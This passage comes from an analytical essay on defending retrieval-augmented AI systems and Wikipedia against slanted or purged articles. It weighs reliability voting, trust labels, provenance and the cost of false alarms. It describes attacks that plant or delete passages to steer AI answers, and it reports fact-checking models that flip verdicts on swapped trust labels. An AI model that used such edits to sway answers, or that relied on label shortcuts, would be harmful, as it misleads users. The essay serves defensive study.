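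A second method estimates reliability from agreement between sources. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, have a model answer a set of factual questions from each source separately. The sources vote on each question, with equal weights at first, and the system treats the winning answer as correct. A source's estimated reliability is

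w = (answers that match the winner) / (answers other than "I don't know")

With N sources, a source with estimated reliability w then gets a voting weight of N·w − 1, and the system repeats the vote until the weights settle. In one example, two of six sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two sources that gave 2018 and 0.89 for the one that gave 2017. By the formula, 2018 gets a total weight of about 1.5 and 2017 gets 4.3, so the system picks the correct date, 2017, even though more sources gave 2018.

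The method also worked on real public figures. It estimated that 17.5 per cent of one politician's claims were true, while fact-checkers put the share at 16.5 per cent. But the dam article would score very well, because its figures for homes and displaced people match those in other sources. If the system asks what happened to the incomes of resettled families, the edited article yields "I don't know", and the formula leaves that answer out, so the omission doesn't lower the source's score.

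Judging sources by agreement can even penalize the page that a fair answer needs most. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a document's credibility from how consistent it is with the other documents. If most pages about the dam come from its owner, the ministry and the tourist board, the university's evaluation will differ from the rest and may be scored as less credible.

Training is the third approach. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples in which documents were labelled as high, medium or low credibility. On news questions with fake articles mixed in, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.204 without labels and 0.315 with them before this training. A trained version scored 0.613. However, the researchers had labelled every fake article low and every real one high, so the result shows that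 a model can learn to use correct labels. The label on a slanted page from a respected site would be wrong, or at least irrelevant.

Labels can also have more influence than they should. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, asked models to judge claims from labelled evidence, then swapped the "high" and "low" trust labels without changing the text. They argue that a label should affect how confident a model is and whether it looks for more evidence, but that the evidence should decide the verdict. After the swap, confidence and requests for more evidence nearly always changed in the right direction. But the swap changed 4 to 23 per cent of confident verdicts from the Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from an existing fact-checking model.

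Further training on fact-checking raised the rate of changed verdicts from 10.5 to 15.0 per cent in the main test of a model with 8 billion parameters. The reward did not depend on the labels, but every claim with a low-trust source in the training data was false, so the model could use the label as a shortcut. Su and colleagues then trained models on each claim twice, swapping the labels the second time but keeping the correct verdict the same. This reduced changed verdicts by 7 to 35 per cent in four of six tests of a smaller model and had no detectable effect on the larger one. None of these tests covered accurate but selective text.

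The fourth method is to answer from each document separately, then combine the answers. Hwang and colleagues compared several versions, using nine sources and short factual questions. Simple majority voting got much worse once more than four sources were mostly false. RobustRAG, which processes passages independently and combines keywords from the results, also got much worse as the number of false sources grew. Weighting the votes by estimated reliability led to a much smaller drop in performance.

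Answering from each page separately and then voting could help in the dam case, because a slanted article would affect only one of the five answers and could not change how the model reads the other four pages. However, the evidence for this method comes from cases of planted falsehoods, and the vote may also discard true findings. If one page reports that families' incomes fell and the other four don't mention incomes, a method that keeps only what several documents share will drop the finding. Someone who wants to suppress a finding would therefore need to remove it from most of the pages that report it, not all of them.

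### The reputation of a whole site

Most ways of measuring trust rate a whole site or kind of source, so an edit to one page gets that same rating. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its source type. Suppose encyclopedias get 0.9 and company websites 0.5. A paragraph on Kestow Power's charitable clinic with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.40 on the company's site. It scores 0.72 if an employee moves it into the encyclopedia and its similarity stays the same.

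As soon as the edit goes live, the employee benefits from the reputation that thousands of other editors built. Four slanted edits will not noticeably lower the average reliability of a site with millions of articles, so the employee loses almost none of that benefit. The better a model becomes at trusting good sites over bad ones, the more such an edit is worth. A site's reputation also carries over to uses its editors never see. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that when a language model wrote fact-checking notes for the social network X, 7.2 per cent of them cited English Wikipedia, more than any other source except Reuters.

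Published rules for model behaviour don't close this gap. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for appropriate scepticism towards low-quality or unreliable websites. That description doesn't cover a slanted edit to a good encyclopedia. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec deny authority to instructions in web pages and other outside material. This is a sensible defence against hidden commands, but it doesn't help with the dam article, which contains none.

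A system can measure trust in units smaller than a whole site. Hwang and colleagues point out that a "source" can be a news site or a single social media account. They also acknowledge that a reliable source may suddenly start spreading bad information, for instance after somebody hacks an account, and that their periodic estimates could be slow to catch it. For a wiki, the natural smaller unit would be the account that wrote each passage. That would connect the charity paragraph to the employee, but it wouldn't connect a deletion to anyone, because a deleted paragraph leaves no passage on the page.

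### Halving the weight of a page

Suppose a model does become wary of the dam article. In the earlier calculation, the loss of two unfavourable findings left five favourable ones against three, and took an ideal reader from even odds to 4 to 1 in the dam's favour. One way to discount the page is to raise its odds to a power w between 0 and 1:

discounted odds = (odds from the page)ʷ

Halving the weight (w = 1/2) lowers the odds from 4:1 to 2:1 and the probability from 80 to 67 per cent, which is closer to the correct 50 per cent.

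Suppose an honest article about another dam also reports five favourable findings and three unfavourable ones, because those are all the findings there are. The correct odds are 4 to 1, but the same discount reduces them to 2 to 1. Because the two articles contain the same evidence, the model discounts both equally, which improves its answer about the first dam and worsens its answer about the second.

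The right discount depends on how many such pages somebody has purged. Let p be that share among pages with these eight findings, and suppose that every purged page has lost the same two. The best estimate without more information is

0.5p + 0.8(1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent, the estimate is 77 per cent, only slightly below the 80 per cent that the page implies. Halving the weight would be right only if p were about 44 per cent. Nobody knows the real value of p, but a model that halves the weight of ordinary encyclopedia articles treats them as if nearly half had been purged.

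If an editor deletes more of the unfavourable findings, no discount of this kind is enough. Suppose the full record has four favourable findings and six unfavourable ones, which makes the correct odds 1 to 4. If the editor deletes four of the unfavourable findings, the page implies odds of 4 to 1. Values of w from 0 to 1 give odds between 1 to 1, where the model ignores the page altogether, and 4 to 1. The discount can make the model less sure of the wrong answer but cannot lead it to the right one, because it weakens the remaining evidence without restoring the deleted findings.

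Searching for missing studies can correct most of the bad answers while barely changing the good ones, which no single discount could do. Suppose, as before, that 10 of every 100 pages with these findings have had the same two studies removed. A search finds the missing studies for 7 of those 10 and correctly finds nothing more for the 90 complete pages. The model can then correct its answer for the 7 pages to 50 per cent. Only 3 of the remaining 93 pages have missing studies, so the best estimate for those 93 is 79 per cent.

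Su and colleagues' results suggest that models already respond to lower trust partly as they should. When trust labels fell, their main 4-billion-parameter model requested further evidence 6.7 percentage points more often. But the researchers recorded these requests without running the searches, so it is unclear whether the extra evidence would have improved the verdicts.

A fair test must include pages that deserve trust. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats how to choose which source to trust when sources conflict as an open problem. It recommends varying dates and provenance while keeping the candidate answers the same, and counting how often a model wrongly changes its answer on matched controls. For slant, the matched control would be an honest page with the same eight findings. Without this control, a model that distrusted everything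 would appear to succeed, but it could reject good sources.

### Signals that should start a search

Provenance, the record of where a text came from and how it changed, is an obvious place to look for reasons to search. People who defend RAG systems have given it little attention. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 42 studies as mainly about attacks that poison documents before retrieval, but only 4 as mainly about defences that repair the store or protect its integrity and provenance.

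The edit history is the most useful signal for a wiki, because it can give a model a reason to suspect an omission and a way to check. A model that compares the current dam article with last year's version would find the deleted paragraph, which names the university's study. It could then look for the study and judge whether the findings belong in the answer. But a developer using a search tool like Anthropic's would have to fetch the history separately, and most websites don't publish one.

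Age is easier to obtain, but it is also easier to misread. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) reports that publication date alone is a poor guide to whether information is current, since a new page can describe an old policy. Pan and colleagues lower a document's credibility label once it passes a certain age. If a system applied that rule to the date of a wiki page's last change, every slanted edit would make the page look fresher. The age of an individual passage is more informative, because other editors have had time to object to an old passage. Even so, the slant in the AGRA article survived for at least four years.

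Independent corroboration matters more than the number of pages that agree, and some models can tell the difference when the prompt makes it explicit. In tests by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second speaker relay the same observation moved them by 5.7. The choices moved a further 58.7 points when the second speaker had a separate observation. This is an encouraging contrast with the older models that Schuster and colleagues swayed by printing a table twice, although the two tests differ in other ways. Schuster and colleagues also made a small model up to 79 per cent less susceptible to repetition by fine-tuning it and adding a prompt about credibility.

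On the web, however, a model would have to work out for itself which pages are unlabelled copies of the same press release. Corroborating what a page says also doesn't show what the page leaves out. To find an omission, a system would have to look for findings that several independent pages report but the encyclopedia article lacks.

Disclosed interests are a poor basis for trusting a source less. If a model gives less weight to edits by people who declare that a company pays them, it penalises those who follow Wikipedia's disclosure rule and still gives full weight to the Portland network's undeclared accounts. An interest is more useful for deciding what to search for. If an editor works for Kestow Power, the missing evidence is probably unfavourable to the dam, and the model should look for evaluations, audits and surveys of the displaced families. A model with a search tool can check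 for this evidence instead of assuming the worst about it, as Milgrom's buyer does.

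## What do false alarms cost?

If a model searches for missing evidence and finds that the page was complete, the false alarm wastes a few seconds. Other responses do more harm. A wiki may undo an honest edit and drive away the editor who made it, and an AI system may discard a sound source. How often these mistakes happen depends partly on the detector and partly on the base rate, the share of edits that are manipulative.

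### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a million edits, or 0.1 per cent, are manipulated. A detector catches 80 per cent of the manipulated edits and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 honest ones. It therefore flags 800 manipulated edits and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 7 per cent of its 10,790 flags are correct.

All three rates are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of the first. The result depends heavily on it:

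| Share of edits manipulated | Manipulated edits flagged | Honest edits flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% |

When this detector flags an edit, the odds that the edit is manipulated rise 80-fold, the ratio of the detector's two rates. Odds of 1 to 999 therefore become only about 1 to 12. Existing detectors are much weaker. The revert-risk model that flags 80 per cent of reverted edits on German Wikipedia also flags 15 per cent of the others. Its developers did not train it to find slant, but if it did so equally well, about one flag in 190 would be right at a base rate of 0.1 per cent.

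Judging whole accounts has the same problem. In the earlier calculation, the alarm caught 75 per cent of campaigns of 100 edits and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest editors. If one account in a thousand ran such a campaign, about 7 per cent of the flagged accounts would actually have run one.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. Putting the 10,790 flagged edits through another check with the same two rates would leave 640 manipulated edits and about 100 honest ones, so 86 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. Two programs trained on similar data would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should probably be done by a person who reads the sources.

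False alarms are easier to measure for detectors of AI-written text than for detectors of slant. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes a study that ran two AI-text detectors on 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. The researchers had set both tools to flag no more than 1 per cent of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, and the tools flagged as many as 5 per cent of the new ones. If the false-positive rate stayed at 1 per cent, no more than about 29 of some 145 flags were wrong. The researchers could measure that rate because nobody had used GPT-3.5 to write the older articles. Slant has no such baseline, because no period of Wikipedia's history is known to be free of it.

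### When acting on a flag pays

Let q be the probability that a flagged edit is manipulated, B the benefit of stopping a manipulated edit, and C the cost of acting on an honest one. Acting on the flag gains qB on average and loses (1 − q)C, so it pays only when

q > C / (C + B)

If leaving a manipulated edit in place is as bad as undoing an honest one, the flag has to be right more than half the time to justify undoing every flagged edit. If it is right only 7 per cent of the time, doing so is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping one manipulated edit is more than about 12.5 times the harm of undoing an honest one. That could be true for an article that AI systems use in thousands of answers, but it is unlikely for one that hardly anyone reads.

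Wikipedia's volunteers have already made this kind of choice about vandalism. ClueBot NG is a program that reverts vandalism automatically. According to its Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*, it catches about 55 per cent of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.25 per cent and about 40 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Its operators switched from the higher rate to the lower one. If 5 per cent of a million edits were vandalism, the lower rate would miss 7,500 more bad edits and wrongly revert 1,425 fewer honest ones. The switch would then make sense only if wrongly reverting an honest edit is more than five times as bad as leaving a piece of vandalism for a person to find.

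If one edit in 1,000 were manipulated, even a slant detector as good as ClueBot NG on its stricter setting would be wrong about most of the edits it flagged. Out of a million edits, it would flag 400 manipulated ones and 999 honest ones.

### What happens to the editors

The harm to an honest editor can outlast the revert. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, studied why the number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell after a peak of 56,400 in March 2007. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and volunteers who could not see the dates judged whether each newcomer had meant well. Newcomers who made unhelpful edits could still count as well-meaning, including those who added non-neutral content, whom a slant detector would flag.

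Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent. In a statistical model that adjusted for the year and the newcomer's initial effort, newcomers who were reverted had about 39 per cent lower odds of staying. The estimated odds were much lower still when the revert was made with a software tool, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true further drop could be slight or nearly total.

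Reverts cannot directly explain the whole loss. Even if all the additional reverted newcomers left when they would otherwise have stayed at the usual rate, the share who stayed would have fallen by only about 3 points, not 14. Deleted articles, impersonal warnings and later disputes may have driven others away, and some of the decline may have been unrelated to how editors treated newcomers. Each half-year's figures also come from only about 80 people.

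An appeal can correct a false alarm only if somebody reads it, and newcomers who protested a revert often got no answer. When they wrote on the article's discussion page, editors who had reverted them using Huggle, a program for judging edits at high speed, replied 7 per cent of the time. Editors who had reverted by hand replied 56 per cent of the time in 2010.

A flag also changes what human reviewers do. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia that showed reviewers a coloured flag when an edit's damage score crossed a fixed threshold. Edits just below and just above a threshold are almost alike, so a jump in reverts there must come mainly from the flag. The table gives the estimates for English Wikipedia.

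| Flag | Reverted, just below the threshold | Reverted, just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| "Likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

At the lowest threshold, flagging an edit tripled its chance of being reverted. A system that only refers edits to a human can therefore still do harm, because the flag influences the human's decision.

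The same study found some good effects. Without a flag, reviewers reverted unregistered editors much more often than registered ones, and flags narrowed that gap. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, reverts rose from 13.5 to 19.2 per cent for unregistered editors and from 4.6 to 14.3 per cent for registered ones. At the two higher thresholds, other people were also slightly less likely to undo reverts of unregistered editors' work. However, the "maybe damaging" flag raised reverts much more for registered editors without a profile page, who are often new (from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent), than for those with one (from 4 to 7.4 per cent). These flags were for damage, which reviewers can usually see. Slant is harder to see, so reviewers might rely more on a flag for it.

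The mistakes of current tools are still measured through disputes. Automoderator is a Wikimedia Foundation tool that automatically reverts bad edits on wikis that opt in. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator puts its false-positive rate at about 1 per cent at one setting, and proposes to approximate false positives by counting reverts that someone other than the original editor later undoes. This measure misses newcomers who restore their own work or give up without complaining. It is also a share of reverts, not of honest edits, so it cannot be compared directly with ClueBot NG's 0.1 per cent.

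### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Defences that filter or balance retrieved documents run on every question, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with. Using their Wikipedia questions, Wu and Saxena measured how much of the generator's five-passage allowance went to relevant pages when the store contained nothing planted.

| Method | Share of places | Relevant pages out of five |
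|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| BRRA | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| BiasDef | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| SMART | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| MMR | 0.34 | 1.7 |

MMR and SMART, which select for variety, nearly halve the relevant material in every honest answer. BiasDef reduces it much less, by about 0.08, although it usually flags something even in an honest set.

The decision rule shows when that loss is worth accepting. With five planted passages, Wu and Saxena found that BiasDef raised the relevant share from about 0.06 to 0.48, a benefit of 0.42. If only relevant pages count, BiasDef is worth using when more than 0.08/(0.08 + 0.42), or 16 per cent, of questions are under attack. With one planted passage, the benefit falls to about 0.05 and the threshold rises to roughly 60 per cent. Somebody who also values less slanted answers would accept lower thresholds. But a single slanted page is closer to the one-passage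 case, and the true share of questions affected is probably far below either threshold.

The Stance-Balancing Middleware did better. Yang and colleagues ran their 210 questions on a clean store with and without it, and had GPT-5.4 rate each pair of answers on five-point scales without telling it which was which. With the middleware, the score for coverage of the arguments rose from 3.995 to 4.505, and relevance rose from 4.719 to 4.876. Source support and accuracy fell by 0.02 and 0.03 points, well within the margin of error. Two people who rated 50 of the pairs preferred the balanced answers on all four measures.

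These results don't show that balancing is harmless, because the test could not produce a false alarm. For a quota, a false alarm means treating a settled question as open, and all 210 questions were about public controversies, where a good answer should cover more arguments.

The Cornell Tech study of deep-research agents tried three other defences. The bluntest was to block eight sites with user-generated content. The agent Co-STORM then retrieved 10.2 web addresses per question instead of 12.5, and it did not search again to replace the missing ones. An automated grader's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores mostly reflect how well the language model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. In their abstract, they state more firmly that blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss is very small.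 Blocking would also remove the whole Kestow Dam article.

The second defence screened what the agents read. A common filter discards text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds hard to predict, because older attacks used garbled strings. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 honest ones of the same length. The planted snippets were slightly easier to predict, so the filter would have discarded honest ones first. Reversing the filter would not help much, because none of the three versions of the test had an AUC above 0.68, and it would penalise anyone who writes smoothly. Having a language model judge every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61 per cent, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how accurate it would be.

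The third defence was tested by checking whether successful attacks made the finished report look unusual. An attacked report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to one another. That comparison is a little unfair, because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a better baseline. In practice, the defender's task is even harder, because there is no clean report to compare against.

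There is little direct evidence on how often a wary model rejects a correct document. The closest result is the label swap by Su and colleagues, in which at least some good evidence must have lost its influence because of a bad label. Automated fact-checking is worse, and WikiCheck marked so many sentences in Wu and Saxena's honest passages as refuted that dropping every page with such a sentence would leave a model with few pages.

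### Honest people who look like manipulators

Some false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same people. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians made 125 accurate edits that favour one cause, and an alarm that adds up the lean of an account's edits is designed to catch that pattern. It cannot distinguish volunteers who believe in a cause from a firm working for a client. It also counts repairs as slanted edits. Restoring the deleted evaluation of the Kestow Dam leans against the dam about as much as deleting it favoured the dam, so a volunteer who regularly repairs such deletions will build up a long one-sided record.

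Filters on retrieved text pose a similar risk to minority views. BiasDef flags passages that are both highly relevant and far from the middle of the debate. A page in which displaced families describe what the dam did to them would probably be both. Wu and Saxena argue that BiasDef keeps honest passages with strong views, because without an attack the answers lay on average 0.069 from zero on the polarization axis, compared with 0.060 with no defence. But the average distance can't establish this, because removing one side's strongest pages could also move the answers further from zero, toward the other side.

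AI copy-editing can produce slant that nobody intended. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using a human expert's comments. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly towards support for self-driving cars, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the advantages of the cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, rewrote the sentence to say that the disadvantages did not outweigh the benefits.

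In a separate trial with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays written largely by a chatbot were 69 per cent more likely to stay neutral on whether money leads to happiness. In an encyclopedia, a drift towards neutrality can soften a finding that should be stated plainly. Asking a model to remove bias also has side effects. GPT-4 made many extra changes when asked to do this with biased Wikipedia text.

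The drift was measured in student essays, so its size on a wiki is unknown. If it does carry over, it would undermine the method of adding up edits. A hundred unrelated volunteers who tidy articles with the same chatbot would all push the wording the same way, and a detector might flag them as one person with a hundred accounts. The articles would still need correcting, but an editor can fix a slanted sentence without knowing whether somebody slanted it on purpose.

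People can also use accusations to silence their opponents. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that where users can report content, disgruntled groups sometimes coordinate their reports against opposing views. Croatian Wikipedia's administrators went further and blocked the people who objected to their slant. An AI system that gives less weight to sources under suspicion would reward the same tactic. The original dam article has five findings on each side. If Kestow Power cast enough doubt on the university for a model to halve the weight of its two findings, an ideal reader's odds would go from even to 2 to 1 in the dam's favour. If the model ignored the university altogether, the odds would be 4 to 1, the same as if the employee had deleted the paragraph, even though the company had edited nothing.

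### Choosing a response by the cost of a mistake

The confidence required varies between responses because C does. The next table applies the decision rule with invented costs. Its last column gives the base rate at which flags from the detector with rates of 80 and 1 per cent would be reliable enough.

| Response | What a mistake costs | C relative to B | Flag must be right more than | Base rate needed |
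|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the edit | Storage, and some privacy | 1/100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Human review | A reviewer's time, and some wrong reverts | 1/20 | 5% | 0.06% |
| Public label | Reputation of an honest editor or page | 1/2 | 33% | 0.6% |
| Lower weight in answers | Worse answers from a sound source | 1 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Blocking | Loss of the editor or source | 5 | 83% | 5.9% |

At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, only logging and human review are justified. Other people would choose different costs, but the order would probably stay the same.

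Logging edits is especially useful against slant, because most of the evidence comes from many edits taken together. Wikipedia's edit filters are rules that react automatically to certain kinds of edit. Its guidance on them, as quoted in the research notes *Wichtige Fragen*, similarly advises volunteers to let a new filter only record edits until they have checked a good number of them, and then to consider having it warn editors or refuse edits. A filter with more than a very small percentage of false positives should usually not refuse edits.

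Volunteers have limited time to review flagged edits. Wikipedia receives about 16 edits a second, or 1.4 million a day, and the illustrative detector would flag about 15,000 of those. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 1,200 hours a day, and checking whether an edit gives a view due weight takes far longer than five minutes. Reviewers could start with articles that AI systems often retrieve, where B is largest.

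The wording of a flag matters too. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, by Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new editors, the group uses a detector of AI-written text to find claims that may not appear in the cited sources, rather than to catch cheats. A person can then check the sources. A flag for slant could similarly point to the removal of a long-standing, well-sourced paragraph, so that the reviewer can judge the paragraph without deciding whether the editor is dishonest.

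Warnings before publication, such as Tone Check, are gentler still, because only the writer sees them. The test plan on Wikimedia Phabricator includes measuring the share of newcomers who see a warning and later return to make an edit that nobody reverts. This is worth measuring, given what Halfaker and colleagues found about newcomers who leave.

An AI system's equivalent of a review is another search, which can correct a slanted answer and leave a sound one unchanged. A label could tell the user that an article has recently lost a critical section, though many readers would take even that as an accusation. Wrongly blocking a source or giving it less weight is harder to correct, because the user sees only the answer and has no reason to complain about a source missing from it. If the system wrongly blocks the university's evaluation, the answer loses the findings on incomes and fish, just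 as it would if Kestow Power had deleted them.
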